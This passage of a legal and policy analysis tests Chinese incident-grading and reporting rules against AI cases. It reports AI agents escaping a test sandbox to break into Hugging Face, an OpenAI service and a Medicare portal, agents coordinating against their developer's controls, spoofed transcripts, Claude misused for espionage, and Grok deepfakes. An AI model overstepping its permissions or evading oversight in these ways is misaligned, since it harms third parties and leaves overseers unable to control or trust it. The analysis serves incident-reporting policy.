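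The case is also a behavioural failure. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack targets inside the sandbox, and no person wanted them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face could not have distinguished the attack from one by a criminal gang, and would have had to respond the same way to either.

The agents also disrupted OpenAI's own systems, where the category is less clear. From 26 June they had administrator control of an internal service that supplies software to the test machines, and on 4 July their heavy use knocked it offline. They had permission to use the service but went far beyond that permission, much like an employee who abuses an office login. This fits "improper operation", though an assessor could also defend "network attack". The same behaviour might therefore be recorded as improper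 operation at OpenAI and as a network attack at Hugging Face.

### Grading the damage

According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one production server, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

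Much of this is irrelevant to the grade. The table compares what the two companies reported with the information needed for grading under the Standard and the Measures' annex.

| Grading factor | What the companies reported | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the system | It hosts other people's models and datasets | Whether officials would treat it as critical infrastructure |
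| Personal information | On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether customer or partner data was affected | The number of people, if any |
| Economic loss | Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists | The cost in yuan |
| Interruption | Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" | Which services stopped, and for how long |
| Important data | Agents took code, internal data and private datasets | Whether any of it could endanger national security or the public |

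On these facts, none of the annex's conditions clearly applies, so Hugging Face could have graded the attack as general and reported nothing. The cost condition is the most likely to change that. Its threshold is 5 million yuan, only about 700,000 US dollars, and a company that rebuilds servers with the help of outside specialists could well spend that much.

Under the Standard's 2007 rule, the system route gives a grade of general if the platform is important and the loss relatively large (1 + 1 + 2 = 4), and relatively major if the platform is particularly important or the loss is severe. Social harm could also raise the grade to relatively major if an assessor accepts that an attack on a shared platform affects the public interest as well as the firms that use it.

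Either result seems low for what OpenAI called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Both methods measure only actual damage, and the agents could have done far more with the access they had. On 13 July they altered files in one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached a released product. If it had, the harm could have spread to users of Hugging Face's software, and the grading elements give no weight to this near miss.

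OpenAI would have to grade the damage to its own systems separately. It reported no effect on customer data or its products, so the grade would depend on its financial losses. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company is spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on a review of its agents' past behaviour. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that spending would pass the threshold for "relatively major" on the second day and for "particularly major" within a month. But the review covers far more than one incident, and the annex counts only direct losses, so a company could reasonably exclude the cost of the review.

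### The victim or the developer

The Measures require Hugging Face to report, because its network was hit. OpenAI would have to report only what happened on its own network.

The Measures probably do not require OpenAI to report an incident on Hugging Face's network, though the text leaves a little room for doubt. In CBL Translations' version, operators must report "any cybersecurity incidents", and OpenAI is an operator too, so one could argue that it must report any incident it knows of, wherever the damage falls. Two other clauses count against this reading. Security and maintenance suppliers have a contractual duty to tell their clients about incidents, which would be largely unnecessary if those suppliers, most of them operators themselves, already had to report incidents on their clients' networks. The Measures also only encourage outside organisations and individuals to report serious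 incidents, and OpenAI was an outsider to Hugging Face's network because it had no maintenance contract with the company.

There is a good case for leaving the reporting duty with the victim. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and told the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The grade depends on the victim's losses, which Hugging Face knew and OpenAI could only estimate from the agents' records. If Hugging Face had filed a report, it would also have had to send the authorities any significant new information immediately, including OpenAI's name.

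This works only if the victim notices. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things that people had not intended. Some of these organisations might never have found out on their own. Each knows at most about its own case, so only OpenAI could see that the incidents had a common source.

A developer's duty to tell the police about a suspected crime is no substitute. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect a crime, but OpenAI would have had to decide whether its own agents' break-in was a crime even though no person had intended it.

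### When the clock starts

In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI dates the Medicare access to 18 June, when it was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as the company could find, no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

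OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament. For each step, the table gives the reading of the Measures under which the reporting period would start at that step.

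| Australian time | Event | The clock starts here if |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, between 4:00 and 5:00 | The agent gets into the portal | The deadline runs from the incident's occurrence |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | The rule also binds the developer |
| 10 September, 2:42 | OpenAI's email arrives in an inbox for tips from the public | Receiving a warning counts as awareness |
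| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff find the email in a daily check | The deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | The deadline runs from when the operator identifies a qualifying incident |

Clifford Chance (2025) implies a June start, almost three months before Services Australia heard of the break-in. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's wording, "identifying a qualifying incident", suggests a start on 15 September or later, since the agency would first have to decide the incident's grade. This reading gives an operator a reason to investigate slowly.

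The reporting clock is best treated as starting at 14:12 on 11 September, when the agency became aware of the incident. In CBL Translations' version, the operator assesses the grade after that point, so the time spent grading counts toward the deadline. The email gave the agency enough to act on, because it described a model that had read internal files and created a test file on the server, which is an intrusion and not just an exploitable weakness. A central state body in China would have had two hours to report, until 16:12.

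The two-hour deadline would apply only if the incident were relatively major, and it was almost certainly general, because no personal information leaked, the portal was not a vital system, and the harm was small. On the usual reading of the Measures, the agency would have had no duty to report it. The two-hour deadline would apply only under the minority view, taken by Latham & Watkins, that the deadlines cover every grade.

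If the Measures did bind developers, OpenAI's four-hour limit would have expired on 12 August at the latest, 29 days before it wrote. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That reason would not justify the delay under the Measures, which allow a partial first report. Kwon also came to the view that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI has since warned the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports, which is much faster but could still be twelve times the Chinese limit.

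An awareness test is harder to apply to a developer than to a victim. Evidence of the Medicare break-in had presumably been in OpenAI's records since June, but nobody had looked for it, and the later review covered billions of runs. If the reporting deadline runs from when staff learn of an incident, developers have little reason to search for one, but if it runs from when the evidence exists, nearly every developer would be late.

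The Hugging Face case raises the same problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. These signs came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not start the reporting clock for it, but they could start one for OpenAI's own network. That clock had started by 5 July at the latest, when staff found that someone had taken over the internal service.

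### What "network attack" leaves out

A defender of the Standard can argue that the label was adequate. Hugging Face had to close the way in, remove the intruder, replace its credentials and call the police, and it could do all of this without knowing anything about the intruder's training. The information a security team normally collects also helped to find the source, since Hugging Face's investigation turned up OpenAI's server name. The Measures call for such clues, and later for a review. Better security at OpenAI would have helped too, and the first part of OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat is security and containment, which a cybersecurity regulator knows how to inspect.

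The opposing argument is that the victim cannot know enough about the cause. METR wants investigators of such cases to establish which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face could not have answered any of these questions. Even a developer that reviewed the agent's transcripts could give the authorities a false account of the cause, because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze's summary.

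Some observers are more concerned about the agents' behaviour than about the damage to Hugging Face. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". Hundreds of agents organised themselves against their developer's controls, and the worry is that the next group may have a more dangerous aim than a test score.

The same behaviour can also be classified differently depending on the victim. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board earlier in the year and left roughly 17,000 posts there. OpenAI did not disclose this until outsiders had published it. Under the Standard, the wiki's owner would probably have filed the posts as spam, under information content. OpenAI's email about Medicare used the term "security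 vulnerability", which would lead a Chinese official towards the security hazard category. Kwon said that staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and so contacted technical people. An official who later read the records of a spam problem, a security hazard and a network attack would have no reason to connect them.

The scheme's defender is right about the emergency, but its critic is right that the authorities would have had no warning in the week before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that its own service had been taken over, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests. The damage was internal and no customer noticed, so the Measures would most likely not have required a report. The attack itself was the first event that might have reached the reporting threshold. An earlier report might not have changed anything, though, since the people in charge of incident response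 at OpenAI did not yet understand what the message board meant.

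## An espionage campaign run with an AI model: GTG-1002

In September 2025, a group chose about thirty organisations to spy on and used Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, to do most of the work of breaking in. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. Unlike in the Hugging Face incident, people chose the targets. The case is misuse because the attackers meant to do harm.

### What Anthropic reported

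Almost all the facts come from Anthropic's own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run programs as well as write them, and misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions".

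People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six key decisions per hacking campaign. It also estimates, based on the number and pace of requests, that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That percentage measures effort and is a poor guide to control, because a person who takes ten minutes to approve a break-in adds almost nothing to the total. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly said in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) that hackers can now hand large parts of their work to AI, but "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

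The model also made mistakes, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's summary first misstated the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. As The Star points out, the company did not disclose how it identified the hackers or name the thirty targets, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or ask the victims about it. Beijing rejected the attribution through Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian, who said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless, and said that China fights hacking in accordance with the law (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's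 Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*).

There is more reason to doubt Anthropic's claim about who ran the campaign than its account of what happened, because it could see the requests arrive on its own servers. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI and concludes that security teams should use AI for defence.

The dispute over attribution does not affect the category or grade, just as not knowing the attacker's identity did not affect them in the Hugging Face incident. To apply the Chinese scheme, we can imagine a foreign group using a Chinese company's coding model against thirty organisations in China. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), a spokesperson addressed a similar idea when asked about reports that the US Department of War was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power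 grids with AI companies.

### Thirty targets, five incidents

Suppose that five of the thirty break-ins succeed. The table grades them under the annex to the Measures, with invented losses.

| Target | Loss | Grade | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government agency | Important data, with a particularly serious threat to national security and social stability | Particularly major | Its own cyberspace office, within 2 hours |
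| Bank that runs critical infrastructure | Records of 1.5 million customers | Relatively major | Its regulator and the police, within 1 hour |
| Technology company | 6 million yuan in direct costs | Relatively major | Provincial cyberspace administration, within 4 hours |
| Chemical manufacturer | Production formulas, 1 million yuan in direct costs | General | Probably none |
| Second technology company | Source code, 400,000 yuan in direct costs | General | Probably none |
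| The other 25 | Nothing | Not an incident | None |

CMS describes a break-in with stolen customer data as a typical cybersecurity incident, and all five clearly belong in the network attack category. The "advanced persistent threat" subcategory suits the whole campaign, but a bank that has found one misused administrator account can't know about the campaign. It might choose "attacks on credentials", while the chemical manufacturer chooses "backdoors" and the agency chooses "exploitation of vulnerabilities". Someone would have to compare several victims to see that "advanced persistent threat" fits them all.

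The 25 failures are not incidents because they caused no harm, although network scanning is a subcategory of network attack. Another national standard, *GB/T 37027-2025*, distinguishes a "network attack" from a "network attack incident" in its title.

The campaign therefore leads to three required reports, each to a different office. Only the agency's report has to reach CAC quickly, because the other two incidents are rated below major. None of the reports has to mention AI. A victim that knew about the model could list it among the clues to the source, but most victims would not know.

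The count could also be higher, because the technology companies might have to record the same theft again under the industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents.

Espionage tends to get low grades because a spy copies data and leaves the systems running. The chemical manufacturer may have lost its main advantage over a foreign competitor, but its direct costs are only for cleanup. The annex makes up for this with its condition on important data, under which an incident can reach the top grade, as AnJie Broad sets out. That condition may not apply to the most sensitive victims, because incidents involving state secrets follow the rules of the responsible agency. The worst theft in the campaign could therefore be missing from the ordinary reports.

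### Would the provider have to report?

The AI provider can see the whole campaign, but its own network is undamaged. The Standard imposes no duty to report and only helps the provider classify what happened. The nearest label is "unauthorised use of resources", under improper operation, because the attackers used the service for a forbidden purpose. But what happened to the provider does not meet the definition of an incident, because the model works as well as it did before.

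The Measures probably do not apply to the provider either, for the same reasons as with OpenAI and Hugging Face. Mayer Brown notes that they create no new substantive obligations, which is another reason to doubt that they imply a duty to report misuse. The operator's duty to tell the police about possible crimes could still apply. Read alone, the sentence that sets out this duty in CBL Translations' version covers an AI company that sees a customer hack a bank. In context, it more likely concerns crimes behind an operator's own incidents. The AI company would at least know that it was seeing a crime, which was much less clear to OpenAI when its agents acted without orders.

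Whether the provider has an incident to grade depends on whether the Guide's network attacks include those that people carry out with a model. If the Guide covers only attacks on AI services, the provider has nothing to report. If it also covers attacks carried out with a model, the grade would have to come from social harm, because the provider's service is unharmed and its business loss is close to zero. If the provider grades the incident relatively major, it should report at once, because spying on a ministry and a bank "may" have a bad effect on society, which is one of three triggers for reporting. Of the other two, one doesn't apply because no users of the AI service suffered, and the five-in-a-day rule would apply only if the provider counted each attempt as an incident.

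The clearest duty comes from outside the incident scheme, in CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI. Article 14 (available in English from CYRILLA, an online collection of laws on digital rights) requires providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report it. Under the article's second paragraph, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act, for example by restricting or ending the service, keep the records and report to the authorities. This requirement is binding and fits GTG-1002 almost exactly.

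The duty in Article 14 has no severity grades and no deadline in hours, so the same duty covers a customer who writes one scam email and a group that steals from a ministry. Article 2 also limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, so Article 14 would not apply if the spies used a version that the company offered only abroad.

### The provider's record and the victims' records

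Anthropic files its cases by attacker, so the label GTG-1002 covers a group, its accounts and everything it tried to do. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, has a page on the GTG-1002 report that also lists Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, tagged with 37 such labels. The GTG-1002 report describes which steps people took and which the model took, how the work moved from target to target, and which defences Anthropic changed afterwards, including the classifiers that flag malicious cyber activity.

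Anthropic's report leaves out almost everything a Chinese assessor would need, such as the cost to each victim, the length of any outage and the number of people whose data leaked. Anthropic could not see most of this. A report from a targeted bank would include all of it but omit the other 29 targets. Combining the victims' reports would not show the whole campaign either, because two of the five victims never filed one.

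Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this problem "detection asymmetry". They argue that in most AI incidents the developer is almost the only one to see the danger early, but it cannot tell whether serious harm followed and has little incentive to report. They therefore argue for mandatory reporting. Their argument applies well here, although Anthropic did publish the case.

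They also applied their own eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and the campaign qualified immediately. This result is questionable because their criterion for immediate escalation lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control, and it is hard to see which of these the espionage met. They also describe the targets as critical national infrastructure, a term Anthropic did not use. Still, they assessed the campaign as a whole, so their result can be more severe than the grades for most of the individual victims.

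### Should the tool affect the category?

A defender of the Standard would say that the use of an AI model should not affect an incident's grade. Criminals use many tools, and the GTG-1002 attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source ones that security testers also use. A bank that has lost 1.5 million records has to respond the same way whether a model or a team of ten people took them. If using a model raised the grade, a small theft with AI could be graded above a large one without it.

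Gomez and colleagues, who set out to design criteria specifically for AI, reached much the same view. They considered using a system's autonomy and the attacker's intention as criteria but rejected both. On intention, they cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which an outbreak triggers a response whether it is natural or deliberate.

The defender's argument is right about grades but slightly overstated for categories, because the Standard classifies malware incidents by tool. "Network attack" is still the right category for GTG-1002. Staff have to find malware on the victim's machines and remove it, but Claude stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout, so victims had no model to remove. Malware would be a better precedent if attackers had left an AI agent running inside the victim's network.

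The tool does matter while an attack is under way, because an AI company can close an attacker's account, while the author of an open-source scanner cannot switch off a downloaded copy. If the model is carrying out most of the attack, closing the account stops most of it, on every target at once. Officials can ask for this only if they know that a model is involved and whose it is, and a report of a "network attack" on a bank gives them no reason to contact an AI company.

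Cutting off the attackers' access to Claude may not stop the intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that, after the first intrusions, the attackers had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams, which could carry on without Claude. The group could also have moved to another company's model, which Anthropic would not have seen. Each victim still has to find the intruders in its own network and close the way in.

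At that stage, the provider's records may be more useful than the ban. The model kept notes for the attackers on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the data it had taken. A provider with access to those notes could tell a bank which passwords to change before the bank identified them itself. It would have to caution that the notes might contain errors, since the model invented some of its results. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate". Under Article 14, a Chinese provider would report the user to the authorities, but neither that article nor the Measures would clearly require it to warn the bank.

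## Many small harms: deepfakes made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, thousands of people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. Grok has a public account on Musk's social network, X. A user could reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture for everyone to see. Such pictures are deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI. Unlike the GTG-1002 campaign, which one group planned and carried out, these requests were not coordinated, and each harmed only one or a few people.

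### What happened on X

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to The New York Times (2026).

The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes one victim, Maddie, a 23-year-old student. One stranger altered a photo of her taken in a bar to put her in a bikini, and a second made the picture more explicit. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no reply. Musk said that X would punish users who made illegal content, but the chatbot kept complying with requests.

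A European Commission spokesperson called the images illegal. Ofcom, a British regulator, made "urgent contact" with X and xAI, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that several countries requested internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok. The US government intervened much less, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). X first let only paying users alter images, then blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide.

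The restrictions on X had a large effect. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, according to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up report by the research group AI Forensics. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures.

### Where the figure of 6,700 an hour comes from

The best-known figure for the volume of these images is 6,700 an hour. It comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, who counted the sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The figure is an average over that period, when the account posted about 161,000 such images. Gomez and colleagues wrongly credit it to AI Forensics and call it a peak. The other top five websites for such content averaged 79 an hour.

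For AI Forensics' first report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, used a Google model to describe them and checked 100 by hand. Of the 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The report gives no hourly figure.

The day Oh measured may not have been the peak. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably depict minors. That averages more than 10,000 an hour over twelve days, so either Oh's day was below average or the two counts used different methods.

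"Thousands an hour" is a safe description, but the number of non-consensual images is less certain. Oh counted suggestive images and Bouchaud counted images of people in minimal clothing, so both counts would include an image made by a woman who asked Grok to put herself in a bikini.

### Which category fits

If a Chinese social network had a similar tool, the images would fall under the information content category in both the Standard and the Guide. The infringement of rights subcategory fits better than pornography, because many of the images show people in swimwear and the main wrong is the lack of consent.

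The data security category fits less well. It includes counterfeiting and privacy violations, and an assessor could argue that a fake made from someone's photo is either. But nobody stole or changed the provider's data, and the response is to remove pictures and change what the model will draw.

The definition of an incident is again an obstacle, because the deepfakes damaged no network, system or data. At least one local government plan, Cangxi County's trial *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* in Sichuan, lists harmful information content as a type of cybersecurity incident but leaves the response to a separate plan.

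### One image, one victim or the whole flood

The platform kept working and lost little, so the system's importance and losses justify a grade of "general" at most. Social harm therefore determines the grade, and the amount of harm depends on what the assessor counts as one incident. The table applies the 2007 rule as if the images had spread in China.

| What counts as one incident | Social harm | Grade |
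|---|---|---|
| One image | One person | General, if it is an incident at all |
| One victim and every image of her | One person, more seriously | General |
| One hour of Oh's day, about 6,700 images | Perhaps thousands of people in many provinces, and the public interest | Relatively major |
| The whole flood, about 3 million images | People in every province, including many children | Probably major |

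The last grade is debatable. The deepfakes easily reached far enough to be particularly major, but the rule's example of harm at that level is social unrest, and its example for major is public panic, while the reaction here was outrage at a company. An assessor who required something close to panic would choose relatively major, but the sexual images of children seem serious enough to justify major.

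The rule also gives no explicit weight to a victim's age. Bouchaud found images of children who appeared to be under five. A single such image would be graded general, as an image of an adult would, because it would harm only "particular people".

Only the platform can count all the images, since victims see only their own pictures and the police see only the complaints they receive. What the platform counts as one incident therefore matters most. At Oh's rate, it would reach the Guide's threshold of five occurrences in 24 hours within three seconds. But if the reporting rule applies only to incidents that are already relatively major, a platform that graded each image separately could grade them all as general and report nothing.

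### The test for the spread of unlawful content

The Measures' annex sets numerical thresholds for the spread of unlawful content, but they apply only to hacked sites. AnJie Broad's English summary omits this condition, so a reader could think that any unlawful content on a covered site counts. JETRO's version and CAC's draft annex of December 2023 both include the condition.

Nobody hacked X to make these images, so the test would not apply. Without the hacking condition, it would give odd results, and the annex does not clearly say whether to add up the views of different images. If assessors added them up, images made at Oh's rate of 6,700 an hour, with one view each, would reach 10,000 views (relatively major) in 90 minutes, 100,000 (major) in 15 hours and 1 million (particularly major) in just over six days. If assessors counted each image separately, 3 million images with 3,000 views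 each would never reach the lowest limit, despite 9 billion views in total.

The time limits, by contrast, would grade some incidents too high. On a very large platform, unlawful content that stays on a page other than the homepage for 24 hours is a particularly major incident, the highest grade. Maddie's pictures were online for about a week, so pictures of one student would get that grade. The limit makes sense for a hacked government website, where a day's delay means the operator has lost control, but not for a social network with millions of pages.

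A provider in China would still have to report the images under Article 14 of CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI. That article does not grade incidents, so the duty to report does not depend on whether the images count as one incident or many.

### Counting related incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to add up small computer incidents that share a root cause. The limits for the combined total include 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users. If a fault in a bank's payment app affects 40,000 clients on Monday, 35,000 on Wednesday and 30,000 on Friday, each failure is below the 100,000 limit, but together they affect 105,000 clients if no client is affected twice.

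The Grok images share one cause, a product that altered photos of real people on request with few limits. Bouchaud's sample supports treating them as one incident, because 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images, an average of little more than two each. Closing a few accounts would hardly have reduced the number of images, while X's changes to the product did reduce it. One report about the product would also be far more useful to a regulator than thousands of reports an hour about individual images.

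It is sensible to define the cause as one missing safeguard in one product, because the provider can repair that. A broader cause, such as "image models can undress people", would group this case with deepfakes from every other website, which no single company could fix. A narrower cause, such as "Musk's post on 31 December", would exclude the earlier images, although Bouchaud's sample, most of which predates the post, already showed the same problem.

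By that definition, the incident continued after X restricted Grok on its platform. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok's separate image tool that appeared to show minors. A provider that closed the case when the number of pictures on X fell would have closed it too early.

Adding up images does not make different kinds of harm comparable, though. Gomez and colleagues rated the Grok deepfakes level 3 out of 5 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, partly because their scale did not fit distress or loss of dignity well.

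### Harms with no start or end

The flood of Grok deepfakes had a visible beginning, but when people become distressed or dependent over months of conversations with a chatbot, no particular message marks the start of the harm. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of a possible mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania.

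Some people in any population of that size are unwell, so this figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the crises. But if ChatGPT causes or worsens even a small share of them, the harm is continuous. Officials would soon ignore a rule that required a report whenever such harm existed, because it would apply every day, while a rule that required a distinct event would never apply.

Counting known cases does not solve the problem either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the 2025 total presumably comes from three records that each describe many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. The increase may therefore reflect changes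 in disclosure more than changes in chatbots. The paper separates three things that a raw count combines: how often people report harm, how many people use the system, and how often each use causes harm.

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Banks already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

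### A worked example of a rate trigger

The figures in this example are invented. A companion chatbot has 2 million weekly users, and over the past six months its monitoring has found signs of crisis in 70 of every 100,000 users a week. The provider must report if the rate rises more than 25% above that baseline, to over 87.5 per 100,000.

| Week | Users | Users with signs of crisis | Rate per 100,000 | Report? |
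|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 2,000,000 | 1,400 | 70 | No |
| After an advertising campaign | 2,600,000 | 1,820 | 70 | No |
| After an update to the model | 2,600,000 | 2,340 | 90 | Yes |
| After many users leave | 1,000,000 | 900 | 90 | Yes |

A simple limit of 1,800 cases a week would give a false alarm after the advertising campaign and miss the last week, when fewer people used the service but each was at greater risk.

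Small services need a longer measuring period. A service with 10,000 users would average seven cases a week, and nine would exceed the limit. If cases occur independently, nine or more would occur by chance in about 27% of weeks.

Whether the trigger fires also depends on what the provider measures. Grok's output rose fourteenfold, from about 35,000 images a day to 489,000. At that pace, a trigger set at double the normal daily number would have fired in under four hours. The share of sexualised images rose much less, from roughly half in Bouchaud's sample to 85% by Oh's calculation. The two used different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but a trigger that waited for the share to double would not have fired. Providers should therefore monitor the total as well as the share.

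The more serious weakness is that a rate trigger treats the baseline as acceptable. If half of Grok's images in the nine quiet days were of people in minimal clothing, the trigger would treat more than 150,000 of them as normal. Providers would also set their own baselines unless a regulator defined what to count. No rate of sexual images of children is tolerable, so each one should count from the start. Rate triggers suit harms that a provider can reduce but not eliminate.

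### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has new rules for some of the services that could cause these slower harms. On 10 April 2026, CAC, SAMR and three other departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) calls the measures the first Chinese rules to focus mainly on how human-like AI can draw people in.

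Providers must assess the safety of their services, take measures against addiction, and give extra protection to minors and elderly people. Article 13 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) requires them to promptly identify security risks to users and take emergency measures.

Requiring a provider to act when a user is at risk suits harm without a clear start, because the provider need not first identify an incident. It would also help with a rate trigger, because a provider that looks for users at risk can count them each week and divide by its total number of users, which it already knows.

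The rules do not appear to use the Standard's four incident grades. CAC's draft of December 2025 called for supervision by category and grade (分类分级监管), but this refers to how the state supervises services, not how serious an incident is. None of the duties above depends on an incident's grade. A provider could therefore help each distressed user it finds without having to tell the authorities that the number of such users had doubled since its last update.

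The rules are also narrow in scope. They would not cover the Grok images, because a tool that alters photos on request offers no continuing emotional interaction. It is less clear whether they would cover a general chatbot. Someone may confide in it every night for a year, but the definition is based on what the service provides, and the provider could argue that it only answers questions.

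## A dangerous capability found before any harm

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. Nobody had used it to do so, so this case involved no harm, unlike that of Grok's images, where the harm was hard to total.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The top level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

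- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra. The night before, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

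OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but its training data might have contained the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all made public only that summer. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. In separate expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

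These are OpenAI's results about its own product, although it planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra too. This section applies the Chinese scheme as if a Chinese developer had made the same finding about one of its models.

### Incident, hazard or neither

Under the Standard's definition, an incident must harm a network, a system, data or business applications. Astra attacked only test targets, so there was no incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word in the same way. It calls the Hugging Face attack an "incident" and treats the Astra finding separately, as "preliminary evidence".

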